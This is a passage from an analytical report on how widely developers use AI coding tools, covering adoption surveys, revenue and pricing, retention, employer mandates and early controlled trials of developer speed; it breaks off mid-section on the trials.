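It is hard to tell even what users do with the tools from one supplier's log. Bick and colleagues compared published analyses of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft chats, each of which used the same 332 categories of work. The share classified as designing computer systems or applications was 16.7% for Anthropic, 0.5% for OpenAI and 0.1% for Microsoft. The gap is partly due to differences in customers and in methods, since the OpenAI analysis classified single messages and the other two classified whole conversations. The Anthropic and OpenAI analyses also left out employers'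 accounts, which many professional developers use.

Download counts are even weaker evidence. Amplifying counts 24.8 million weekly downloads of agents that run in a text terminal from npm, a public library of software packages. Evans Data estimates that there are 27 million developers in the world, only slightly more than that weekly total. The count can include repeated downloads of the same package by automated systems, and it omits people who install Claude Code by the method Anthropic recommends.

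An employer knows how many developers it has, so it can calculate what share of them use a tool. The result still depends on the period and on whether it divides by licences or developers. A company with 200 developers and 160 licences for an AI tool might log 144 active accounts over four weeks, 90 in a typical week and 60 on a typical day. It could truthfully report that 90% of licences are active, that 72% of its developers use the tool monthly, that 45% use it weekly or that 30% use it daily. Some of the 56 developers who never appear in the log may use another tool on a personal account.

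DX and similar firms combine records from many employers, which gives a larger sample but not a random one. Companies that pay to measure their developers' productivity are probably larger and more interested in AI tools than most.

An active user in a company's usage log is an account that a person or an automated script used at least once in the period for whatever the company counts as activity. For a coding agent, that might be a day's work or one abandoned request. Logs are better evidence of use than people's memories, but they do not show whether the developer chose the tool, kept its output or would miss it.

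### How the figures compare

| Source and date | Who or what it covers | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, early 2025 | US tech workers on two paid panels | Ever used a language model for work | 91% |
| Bick and colleagues, August 2025 to May 2026 | US software developers | Uses generative AI for the job | 79% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard, late 2024 | Danish workers in 11 occupations | Ever used a chatbot at work | 60% |
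| Epoch AI, July 2026 | US workers who design systems or software | Uses AI for that task | 57% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US technology industry employees | Uses AI daily at work | 44% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, May 2026 | US information businesses | Used AI in the past two weeks | 40% |
| Daniotti and colleagues, end of 2024 | Python functions by US GitHub users | Written by AI | 29% |
| Amplifying, July 2026 | Public pull requests on GitHub | Carried an agent's mark | 22% |

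The figures range from 22% to 91% mostly because their definitions differ. Only Bick and colleagues measure the share of software developers who use AI at work, as the headline figures from opt-in surveys do. Their result of 79% is close to the 81% that Stack Overflow's 2025 survey found among professional developers.

Over the four pooled waves, AI use among software developers was about 5 percentage points above the average for computer and mathematical occupations. If they had the same lead in May 2026, when that average reached 78%, about 83% of them used AI, the same share as in Stack Overflow's 2026 survey. Each wave includes so few developers that the exact match is a coincidence, but the estimate suggests that Stack Overflow's figure is not badly wrong.

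JetBrains' 90% is harder to explain by how use was defined, because JetBrains asked about regular use, a stricter standard that should have lowered its figure. Some of the gap could be real, since JetBrains' survey was worldwide and the American one may have missed people who use only code completion. Self-selection could account for the rest if it was about as strong as in the vaccination surveys.

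The traces in code are consistent with high adoption. If 90% of developers used agents every week, but each let an agent sign only 20% of their pull requests, 18% of all pull requests would carry an agent's mark.

Daily use remains the least certain figure. Gallup found that 44% of technology industry employees used AI daily, and JetBrains found that 68% of developers used agents daily. Both could be right, because Gallup's figure includes employees who aren't developers. If developers were half of the industry's employees, 44% overall could mean that 68% of developers and 20% of their colleagues used AI daily, but 50% and 38% would be equally plausible. None of these sources gives daily use for a random sample of developers, so they don't show whether the opt-in figures for it are too high.

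## Revenue, prices and the cost of serving developers

Surveys and usage logs can show that developers use AI tools, but payment is better evidence that someone wants them, because buyers give up money they could have spent on something else, while answering a survey is free. Billing records also cover every customer, not just those who choose to respond to a survey.

Payment proves demand only at the price people pay. Suppose that 1,000 developers each pay $20 a month for a tool that costs $50 a month per person to supply, and that only 300 of them would pay $50. The supplier has 1,000 paying customers but would lose 700 of them if it charged enough to cover its costs. The customer count doesn't show this while investors cover the losses.

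### Subscribers and annualised revenue

Most published figures for these products are for annualised revenue, also called run-rate revenue. The State of AI, an industry news site, defines this as the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. For a fast-growing company, that can be far more than it has earned in any actual year. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, estimates the company's annualised revenue at $80 billion for the end of October 2026. The accounts that Sacra summarises imply revenue of only about $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Both figures can be right, because the $80 billion is what Anthropic would earn in a year if every month were like October.

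| Product | Paying users | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million (January 2026) | About $0.6–1.1 billion, calculated from list prices |
| Claude Code | Part of wider Claude plans | Over $2.5 billion (February 2026) |
| Cursor | On the order of a million | $2.7 billion (mid-2026) |
| Codex | Part of ChatGPT plans | Part of OpenAI's wider revenue |

Copilot has the clearest subscriber count. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, reported 4.7 million subscribers in January 2026. If all of them paid $10 a month for the cheapest plan, they would bring in $564 million a year, or $1.07 billion at the business price of $19. The true figure could be higher, since some plans cost more and heavy users now pay extra.

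Claude Code passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, according to the investment site inter.capital. It passed $2.5 billion the following February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, in which an analyst calls it the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth. Anthropic's total revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year, so Claude Code made up roughly 13% of it. The same share of October's $80 billion would be about $10 billion, but the share could easily have doubled or halved since February.

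Cursor's annualised revenue passed $1 billion by the end of 2025 and had reportedly reached $2.7 billion by mid-2026. Bao (鲍) gives both figures in *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a history of the company on a Chinese financial news site. Cursor has in the order of a million paying users, according to the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) in *Cursor做到600亿美元，还是没逃出模型厂的手掌心* (2026). Newer figures will be harder to find because SpaceX has since bought Cursor. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that SpaceX had $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter, but that total also includes its Grok chatbot and the computing capacity it leases to other companies.

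Codex is the hardest of the four to assess because OpenAI sells it as part of ChatGPT plans, and someone who pays for ChatGPT may never use Codex.

None of these figures isolates professional developers. A student or a marketing manager can subscribe to Claude Code, while a bank's programmers may use the same models under a general contract that isn't labelled as coding. Anthropic's accounts suggest that most of its revenue comes from organisations. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers who each spent $100,000 or more in a year supplied 74% of it. The other 26% came from about 40 million smaller customers, or around $230 each. Developers are probably among the more expensive users inside those organisations. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that people on Anthropic's enterprise plan who don't write code cost their employers less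 than $75 a month on average.

Adding the products' revenues together would also count some money twice. If a developer pays Cursor $20 and Cursor pays Anthropic $15 of that to use a model, the two companies report $35 of revenue between them, but the developer has spent only $20.

### Why flat prices became hard to sustain

Copilot launched at a fixed monthly price, which suited code completion. Each suggestion requires a model to read a little code and write a line or two, and a developer's typing speed limits the number of suggestions. Agents do not have that limit, and at each step of a task the model usually has to process the instructions and everything it has done so far. The cost depends on the number of tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. One request for a new feature can use more tokens than weeks of code completion, and a developer can run several agents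 at once.

An example shows how this affects a fixed price. A developer pays $100 a month for one of Anthropic's Max plans, which include Claude Code. Sacra lists the price of the plan and of the tokens, and the rest is invented:

- The agent uses the Opus 5.5 model, for which customers who pay by use are charged $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.
- For each task, it calls the model 25 times. Each call reads 40,000 tokens and writes 1,000.
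- Nine-tenths of what the model reads is repeated from earlier calls and costs a tenth of the normal price.
- Serving the developer costs Anthropic half of what it would charge a customer who pays by use.

Each task then reads a million tokens, which would cost a pay-per-use customer $0.76, and writes 25,000, which would cost $0.50. The total is $1.26, so the task costs Anthropic half that, $0.63.

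| Subscriber | Tasks a month | Value at usage prices | Cost to Anthropic | Left from the $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | $50 | $25 | $75 |
| Medium | 100 | $126 | $63 | $37 |
| Heavy | 400 | $504 | $252 | −$152 |

Anthropic starts to lose money on a subscriber who runs about 159 tasks a month, or eight per working day. With six light users, three medium and one heavy, it keeps $408 of the $1,000 they pay. If two of the light users start to run agents all day, it loses $46 on the same ten people. The price hasn't changed, and a survey would still find ten users.

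The example also shows that a discounted subscription can be profitable. The medium user pays $100 for tokens that would cost $126 at usage prices, and Anthropic still makes money on her. People who argue that subscriptions are subsidised often compare them with usage prices, which exaggerates the subsidy because usage prices include a profit.

The size of that profit matters a great deal. Before Anthropic published its accounts, the data firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of supplying customers, was about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. Direct costs would then be about 56% of revenue, close to the half assumed here.

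A supplier can respond by limiting heavy users, charging them more or billing everyone for what they use. Anthropic's enterprise plan already charges $20 per person per month plus a fee for every token. Charging by use removes the loss on heavy users, but customers no longer know their bill in advance.

### How customers reacted

Two changes in 2025 angered customers without visibly slowing sales. In June, Cursor replaced the 500 fast requests in its $20 plan with $20 worth of model use. Some customers used that up within days and faced unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised in July and offered refunds. Later that month Anthropic announced weekly limits for Claude subscribers, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of them. It said one customer had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of its models on a $200 plan.

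Many subscribers complained online, but both companies kept growing. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $4 billion in July 2025 to over $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Cursor passed $1 billion in the same period. Either company might have grown faster without the changes, but customers did not leave in large enough numbers to stop their growth.

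GitHub made a bigger change in June 2026, when it replaced Copilot's fixed request limits with credits that chat and agents use up, and added a temporary bonus to soften the change. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) reports that business customers received $30 of credits per person each month until the end of August and $19 after that, for the same subscription price. The allowance on the more expensive enterprise plan fell from $70 to $39. Individual subscribers still got a bonus in late August, according to ChangeRadar's price-tracking page *GitHub Copilot*. The $100 plan, for example, came with $200 of credits. Code completion uses no credits on any of the individual plans, which fits the view that agents are what makes a flat price expensive to offer.

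Little changed for light users. Chen (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Moves to Usage-Based Billing in 2026*, puts a chat session with one of the better models at about $0.21, so $19 buys about 90 sessions, or four to five per working day. Heavy users of agents reported paying $150 to $250 a month on top of their subscription, and Chen describes teams sending simpler tasks to cheaper models. These reports come from people with large bills, so they don't show how common such bills are.

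GitHub also turned some customers away. In late August it was still refusing new subscribers to its paid individual plans, and it announced that it would reopen sign-ups for businesses with new billing terms (GitHub, 2026). A company rarely refuses customers who are profitable to serve, so GitHub was probably either losing money on new subscribers or short of computing capacity. Either way, demand exceeded what GitHub was willing to supply at that price.

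The count of 4.7 million subscribers dates from five months before the change, so it cannot show how many people cancelled after June. Some employers have become more careful. The research firm Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes organisations that have pulled back because of usage charges, and companies that struggle to work out the total cost of AI. Part of their difficulty is that few have measured what they get in return.

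### The argument that demand rests on subsidy

The technology writer Ed Zitron is probably the best-known proponent of the view that AI companies have attracted demand by selling below cost. In 2024 he warned of a "subprime AI crisis", in which businesses come to depend on artificially cheap AI and get into trouble when suppliers have to raise prices. On this view, the revenue figures above are real but temporary, and many customers would leave if they had to pay the full cost.

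Cursor's early history supports him. Bao reports that its gross margin stayed negative while its revenue grew rapidly, so it spent more on serving its customers than they paid. Much of that money went to the companies whose models it used. One employee told reporters that in Cursor's early days its payments made up 40% to 50% of Anthropic's revenue. If so, Cursor's investors were paying for part of the apparent demand for Anthropic's models.

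Anthropic's own accounts for 2025 also support him, but those for 2026 do not. Anthropic published the accounts in the prospectus for its planned share sale, and *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Sacra and Tully, 2026) gives its revenue and computing spending. The first-quarter spending below is the nine-month total minus the later quarters.

| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing |
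|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | $2.5 billion | $4.4 billion | $0.58 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Computing costs here include developing new models as well as answering customers' requests. In 2025 Anthropic might therefore have covered the cost of serving its customers and still spent more on computing than it earned. In 2026 its revenue exceeded both costs combined, so its customers as a group must have paid more than it cost to serve them. This is strong evidence against the claim that Anthropic still sells below cost overall.

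*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reported that revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter to $17 billion, after growing 144% the quarter before. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million. It blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by $4.3 billion, or about 80 cents for each additional dollar of revenue.

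The operating loss also includes about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, which has nothing to do with the cost of serving developers. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company prefers an adjusted figure that also leaves out the shares it gives its staff, which puts its margin at 15%, down from 19%. This makes the business look somewhat more profitable than it is, since without the shares Anthropic would have to pay its engineers in some other way. The net loss of $23.3 billion is much less relevant, because nearly all of it reflects the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

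All of these figures cover the whole company, including chatbot subscribers, scientists, law firms and every business that builds Claude into its own products, so they cannot show whether developers on flat-price plans are profitable. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from customers who pay by use and $6.9 billion from subscriptions, and spent $18.8 billion on computing. If serving the customers who pay by use took 40 cents of each dollar they paid, it cost $10.5 billion, leaving $8.3 billion of the computing bill for serving subscribers and developing new models. Before other costs, subscriptions would then have made a profit only if development took more than $1.4 billion of that $8.3 billion. Development very likely took more, but the 40 cents is only an assumption. At 60 cents, subscriptions would be profitable even if development cost nothing.

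Still, 79% of the revenue came from customers who pay for each token, so a flat-price bargain can't explain their demand. Their bills rise with every task, and they could stop at any time.

Supporters of the industry also reply that the cost of a given task keeps falling. Rijo reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. If that applied to the whole bill, a customer could do two-thirds more tasks for the same money. This is the company's own estimate and covers one change of model, but competition is also pushing prices down. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, its revenue would have been about 3% higher for the same usage.

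Falling prices help a supplier only if its costs fall at least as fast. Cursor managed this by building its own models on top of Kimi, a Chinese model that anyone can download and adapt. TMTPost reports that Cursor's gross margin then recovered. Cursor could serve its customers more cheaply this way, so it didn't have to wait for them to accept the full price of Anthropic's models, contrary to what the subsidy argument would have predicted.

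The other common reply, that buyers have accepted higher bills, is true, but bills have risen mostly because buyers use more, not because the price per token has gone up. According to Tully, the number of customers spending over $100,000 a year with Anthropic rose from 950 in September 2025 to about 11,900 a year later. That shows strong demand at current prices, but not what would happen if prices doubled. Copilot's new billing is closer to such a test, because heavy users now pay far more for work they used to get for a fixed price, but the results aren't known yet.

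Zitron's argument could still apply to Anthropic's customers. The five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. If some of them resell its models at a loss, as Cursor once did, their investors are still paying for part of the demand. But the subsidy would have to be very widespread to explain most of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic has also used little of its own investors' money. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the company profitable (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

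The larger risk now is how much Anthropic has committed to spend. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives the total as $895.4 billion, mostly for computing, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters of revenue like the third would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due. Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of its main infrastructure contracts by value, even if it doesn't need the capacity. It has enough cash for the first year, but after that it needs revenue to keep growing quickly. If growth stalled, it would have to raise prices, cut other spending or ask investors for more money, and the subsidy that Zitron describes could return.

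Such a failure would hurt Anthropic more than it would hurt demand for AI coding tools. Sacra notes that independent companies already sell access to Kimi K3, a newer version of the model that Cursor built on. They don't have to recover the cost of developing it, so they can charge less without losing money. Developers who could no longer afford Claude would probably have to accept a somewhat weaker model, but they wouldn't have to go back to writing all their code by hand.

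## Retention, switching between tools and employer mandates

No single adoption figure can show whether developers stay with AI coding tools, or whether they chose them in the first place. A company's revenue can rise even while most people who try its product give it up, because new customers can replace the ones it loses. Employees may also use a tool only because their managers track their use of it.

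### How a retention curve works

Suppose two coding tools each attract 1,000 new users a month. Tool A loses 60% of its users within two months of their joining and none after that. Tool B loses 30% of its remaining users every month. The table follows the 1,000 people who joined each tool in January.

| Months after joining | Still using tool A | Still using tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
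| 1 | 500 | 700 |
| 2 | 400 | 490 |
| 3 | 400 | 343 |
| 5 | 400 | 168 |
| 11 | 400 | 20 |

B looks better at first and has more total users from February to May. In June A has 3,100 users and B has 2,941, so a survey that month would find little difference. By December A has 5,500 and B has 3,287. If both tools then stopped attracting newcomers, A would keep 4,800 of its users and B would soon have almost none. Only A's curve levels off, which is the sign of fit that Schultz described.

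### Who keeps paying

Card payments show part of the actual retention curve for general AI subscriptions. According to Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, ChatGPT kept just over 89% of its paying customers after one quarter and 74% after three. Anthropic kept nearly 85% after one quarter. Most AI tools kept only 20% to 40% after three. ChatGPT lost about 11% of its customers in the first quarter and about 9% of the remainder per quarter over the next two, so its curve had barely begun to flatten.

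Card records don't show whether someone who pays for ChatGPT or Claude uses it for code. They also omit developers whose employers pay, and people on annual plans may still appear as customers long after they stop using the product.

With receipts from several suppliers, analysts can follow the same person from one product to another. YipitData, which analyses a panel of people's emailed receipts, looked at 2,439 people who paid for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of 2025. Six months later, 67.5% still paid for both, 24.7% paid only for Claude, 5.0% paid only for ChatGPT and about 3% paid for neither. This means 72.5% still paid for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of people who had started with ChatGPT alone, but 97% still paid for at least one of the two products.

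That 97% is probably higher than it would be for newcomers. People who pay for two assistants are unusually keen, and many who give up after a month or two would have left before YipitData's count began.

The closest equivalent for a coding tool is YipitData's *Cursor Cancelers' Direct Claude Subscription Rate Rose 11.3 Points*, which compares 324 people who received a cancellation email from Cursor between July 2025 and January 2026 with 1,125 paying users who did not. The share with their own Claude subscription rose from 19.4% in spring 2025 to 54.3% a year later among those who cancelled, and from 26.0% to 49.6% among those who stayed. Most of the increase among those who cancelled therefore reflects Claude's general growth.

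Nearly half of the people who cancelled had no visible Claude subscription. Some may have moved to an account that their employer pays for, or have their receipts sent to another address. Others may have given up on AI tools altogether. This last group matters most for category fit, but the receipts don't show who belongs to it. The data also don't give Cursor's cancellation rate. The 324 people who cancelled make up 22% of the 1,449 people in both groups, but YipitData chose the groups to compare them, not to measure how many people leave, and some of the other 1,125 may have lapsed without an email.

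Suppliers often report net revenue retention, which compares what a group of existing customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, puts Anthropic's at 900% and attributes it to customers who started small and expanded. The measure can be high even when many customers have left. Suppose ten companies each spent $1,000 a month last year. If six have left and the other four now spend $22,500 each, the group pays $90,000 instead of $10,000, and the supplier can report 900%. There is no sign that Anthropic lost close to that share of its customers, but the 900% figure doesn't rule it out. The figure also covers the whole company, not just Claude Code.

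Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that many of Anthropic's customers have made no multi-year commitment. Their spending therefore reflects what they want now, but it could also fall quickly.

### Product shares and switching

Developers have changed tools quickly. About 3% of those JetBrains surveyed in spring 2025 used Claude Code at work. The share rose to about 12% by September 2025 and more than tripled again by mid-2026.

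| Used at work | JetBrains, January 2026 | JetBrains, May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18% | 39% |
| GitHub Copilot | 29% | 21% |
| Codex | 3% | 16% |
| Cursor | 18% | 12% |
| Any AI tool | 90% | At least 90% |

The last figure is a minimum because 90% used agents weekly, and agents are only one kind of AI tool.

If the two surveys reached similar people, Cursor lost at least a third of its users in about five months, and Copilot lost more than a quarter. The losses must be larger if new users replaced any of those who left. However, the surveys differed somewhat in recruitment and weighting, and Cursor's decline was steepest in China, where its share fell from 28% to 16%.

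Together, Copilot and Cursor lost 14 percentage points while Claude Code and Codex gained 34, so most of the gain can't have come from people abandoning the older two. Many developers must have added a tool or moved from a chatbot or a smaller product. Claude Code is the main tool for most of its users, since 31% of all developers use it more than any other AI coding tool.

The steady 90% is good evidence of category fit because it limits how many developers can have stopped using AI. In January, 10% of developers did not regularly use AI at work. Even if all of them had started by mid-2026, at most 10% of developers could have stopped without overall use falling below 90%. At least 80% of developers would therefore have used AI at both times, or 89% of January's users. If self-selection inflated the surveys and the true share was 80% both times, the same reasoning gives a minimum of 75%.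 Neither calculation allows for people who joined or left the profession, but few would have done so in five months.

The evidence of fit is much weaker for individual products. Copilot led the market for years but lost its lead within months after a better agent appeared. The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that Copilot's daily installs in VS Code, a widely used code editor, peaked and then declined within six months after Claude Code and Codex arrived in mid-2025. Installs measure how many people start using a tool, so the decline means that fewer people were starting to use Copilot, but not necessarily that more were leaving.

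Not all data show Copilot and Cursor declining. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, 61% of respondents had used Copilot in the previous six months and 51% had used Claude Code. Someone who dropped Copilot in December would still count as a user, which may explain Copilot's lead. Cursor's annualised revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2026 even as its share of developers fell, so its remaining customers were probably paying much more.

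Businesses also tend to add a supplier before they drop one. Ramp provides company payment cards and can see which AI firms its customers pay. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that 19.5% of these customers paid Anthropic in January 2026 and 35.9% paid OpenAI. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reports that about 79% of OpenAI's customers also paid Anthropic, but that can't be right, because it would be 28% of businesses, more than the 19.5% that paid Anthropic at all. The figure would make sense if it meant that 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, in which case about 15% of businesses paid for both.

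By August, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Ramp (2026) says that switching between the two is easy and that businesses are reluctant to commit to either. Ramp's customers are more interested in technology than most companies, as Axios notes, so businesses in general may move more slowly.

### Satisfaction and Ellis's question

In January 2026, Claude Code had the highest satisfaction score (91%) and net promoter score (54) of any AI coding tool in JetBrains' survey. A net promoter score is based on how likely people say they are to recommend a product, on a scale from 0 to 10. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from −100 to 100.

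Neither score measures how users would feel if they lost the product, which is what Ellis asked. A developer may be satisfied with Claude Code and recommend it, yet hardly mind losing it because Codex would do nearly as well. Another may find it irritating but be unable to meet her deadlines without it. Both scores also leave out people who had already stopped using the tool. Claude Code's share more than doubled after that survey, and the newer users may be less enthusiastic than the early ones.

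A survey could separate product fit from category fit by including Ellis's question twice, first about the developer's main tool and then about all AI coding tools together. METR's recruitment for a follow-up trial suggests that some developers would miss the whole category. VibecodedThis reports in *Developers Won't Work Without AI, and That's Starting to Worry Researchers* that some declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

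### Employers that require or reward use

Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools each week and tracked token use on internal leaderboards, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Amazon said usage would not count in performance reviews, but several employees believed managers were watching it. Some employees used an in-house agent platform for needless tasks to raise their token counts.

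Amazon later closed one of these rankings, called Kirorank. According to Heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that it had started with "good intentions" but that inflated token use had cost the company money. Amazon's official reason, 404 Media reports, was that the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging use. One employee admitted to cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough, and would have counted as an AI user in any of the adoption surveys.

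Engineers at other large companies told Gergely Orosz about similar behaviour, which he reported in *The Pulse*. One Microsoft engineer, worried about job security, asked AI questions that the company's documentation answered faster, and had it build prototypes to throw away. At Salesforce, a tracking tool displayed a minimum expected spend, at one point $100 on Claude Code and $70 on Cursor. Some developers reached the minimum by having the tools build things unrelated to their jobs. These accounts come from a handful of people, so they can't show how common the practice is.

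Tracking does not always lead to waste. Shopify also ranked its engineers by token use, but its head of engineering looked into what the biggest spenders were doing. The company later renamed the ranking a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an engineer's spending suddenly jumps, Shopify cuts off their access until they confirm that the spending was intentional.

Uber spent its entire 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, after ranking teams by how much they used the tools, according to Fortune (2026). Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not yet connect the increased use of Claude Code with more useful features for customers. Uber kept the tools, and its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said in August that four times as many employees now used the most advanced AI tools and that the cost per token had fallen. Rogelberg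 (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, notes that Naga did not say whether Uber was using more or less computing than before. The overspend is poor evidence of demand because Uber had rewarded heavy use, but the company's decision to expand access once it knew the cost is better evidence.

Some pressure to use AI seems common, since 60% of employees in Atlassian's 2026 survey had employers who treated AI use as an indicator of productivity. That pressure is weaker than a requirement, because a developer can ignore it more safely.

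### Whether required use counts as demand

If an employer requires developers to use a tool, their use may show only that they want to keep their jobs. The invented work at Amazon and Salesforce strengthens this objection, because people don't normally have to make up tasks for a tool they need. Still, someone who pads their total may also use the tool for real work. A minimum spend is a target for quantity, so a developer who relies on AI every morning could still miss it.

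Employers are customers too, and they pay most of the bills. A mandate is clear evidence that an employer wants its staff to have a tool, though the employer may be wrong about the benefits. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, found Amazon's incentives unhealthy but told Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, that most people won't try a new way of working without some incentive. On this view, a mandate may only speed up a change that developers would later welcome. Comparing use before and after an employer drops its targets would test this, because developers who had come to value the tools would keep using them.

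Padding probably explains only a small part of suppliers' revenue. Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days while an employee-built leaderboard ranked them. Gergely Orosz estimates that those tokens would cost $900 million at list prices, but thinks Meta's discounted bill could have been as low as about $100 million. The lower figure seems closer, because agents mostly reread the same text, which is billed at a reduced price. With the prices and token mix from the earlier Max subscriber example, the tokens would cost about $74 million at list prices. Even if Meta had paid Anthropic $100 million and all of it had been wasted, that would have been only about 4% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026.

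Widespread use also came before most of these schemes. Stack Overflow found that 62% of its respondents used AI tools in 2024, while the earliest token leaderboard that Orosz knows of is Shopify's, from 2025. But milder encouragement was already common by then. In the Danish survey of late 2024, 41% of workers used chatbots where employers did nothing, and far more did where employers encouraged it. Some of that gap may exist because employers who favor chatbots hire people who already use them, but the 41% is the better estimate of use without encouragement.

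Many developers also pay for the tools themselves. YipitData's *21.4% of Cursor Subscribers Paid for Claude Max* tracked 1,710 people who had subscribed to Cursor before June 2025. The share who also paid $100 to $200 a month for Claude Max rose from 1.4% in early 2025 to 19.9% in the second quarter of 2026. Among 3,752 Copilot subscribers, it rose from 0.4% to 8.0%. Some may have claimed the cost from an employer, but few people would spend that much on a second tool just to satisfy a manager. These subscribers are probably among the most enthusiastic developers, so the data show that strong voluntary demand exists, but not how widespread it is.

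How much mandates inflate the adoption figures depends on how many people would stop using AI if they could. Suppose that 60% of developers are under pressure to use AI, as in Atlassian's survey, that 90% of developers use it both in that group and outside it, and that a fifth of the users under pressure would stop if they could. Voluntary use would then be about 79%. For it to fall to 50%, about three-quarters of the users under pressure would have to want to stop, which is hard to reconcile with how many people pay for the tools themselves. Mandates could distort the figures for daily use more. If a third of the daily users under pressure would otherwise use AI less often, JetBrains' figure of 68% would fall to 54%, even before any correction for self-selection.

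## Controlled experiments on developer speed

Employers mostly buy AI coding tools hoping to get more or better software, and adoption figures can't show whether they get it. To find out, an employer would need to know what the same developers would have produced without the tool. Nobody can observe this directly, but researchers can estimate it by randomly choosing who can use the tool.

### What random assignment adds

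Comparing users with non-users is misleading because early adopters tend to differ from other people. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had already adopted coding agents produced more research than those who had not. Anthropic then gave two months of Claude Code to 400 randomly chosen researchers who had not yet adopted an agent. Over the next six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than researchers without access, but produced no more papers. So some of the early adopters' lead probably comes from the kind of researchers they are. But the early adopters had also used agents for longer, and six months is a short time to finish a paper.

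A randomised trial decides by chance who gets the tool, so the two groups are alike on average in skill, enthusiasm and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any difference in their results must come from the tool or from luck, and the confidence interval shows how much luck could plausibly account for. The interval is like a survey's margin of error, but it reflects chance in who got the tool rather than in who was sampled. A trial can therefore give a sound estimate for a group of volunteers, though not necessarily for anyone else.

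### Early trials, 2022 to 2024

The first well-known trial took place in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot went on general sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them Copilot, which at that time only completed code. Everyone had to write the same simple web server in JavaScript. The task was finished when the server passed 12 automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more, up to $160.

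Developers who finished the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it. That is 56% less time, with a confidence interval from 21% to 89%. Taking 56% less time means working at about 2.3 times the speed, though people usually quote the result as "56% faster".

The task was small and self-contained, and similar programs were probably common in the code used to train the model. The averages also leave out the 10 people with Copilot and the 15 without it who didn't complete the task and the survey. If these people were mostly slow, the true gain was probably somewhat larger. Several of the researchers worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft, so they had an interest in the result.

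In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) describe a more realistic test, run at Google in the summer of 2024. They asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service to existing code spread over ten files. Half could use three internal AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code and wrote code from a plain-language request. Engineers with these features took 96 minutes on average, and the others took 114. After adjusting for seniority and daily hours of coding, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the interval around that estimate ran from 40% less time to 3% more. *Dear Diary* (2024) cites a test of Copilot at ANZ Bank that used programming exercises and found an average gain of 42%.

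Set tasks are easy to time, but they make up little of a developer's normal work. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) instead counted the pull requests that nearly 5,000 developers completed in their normal jobs. The developers worked at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which each gave Copilot to a randomly chosen group before the rest.

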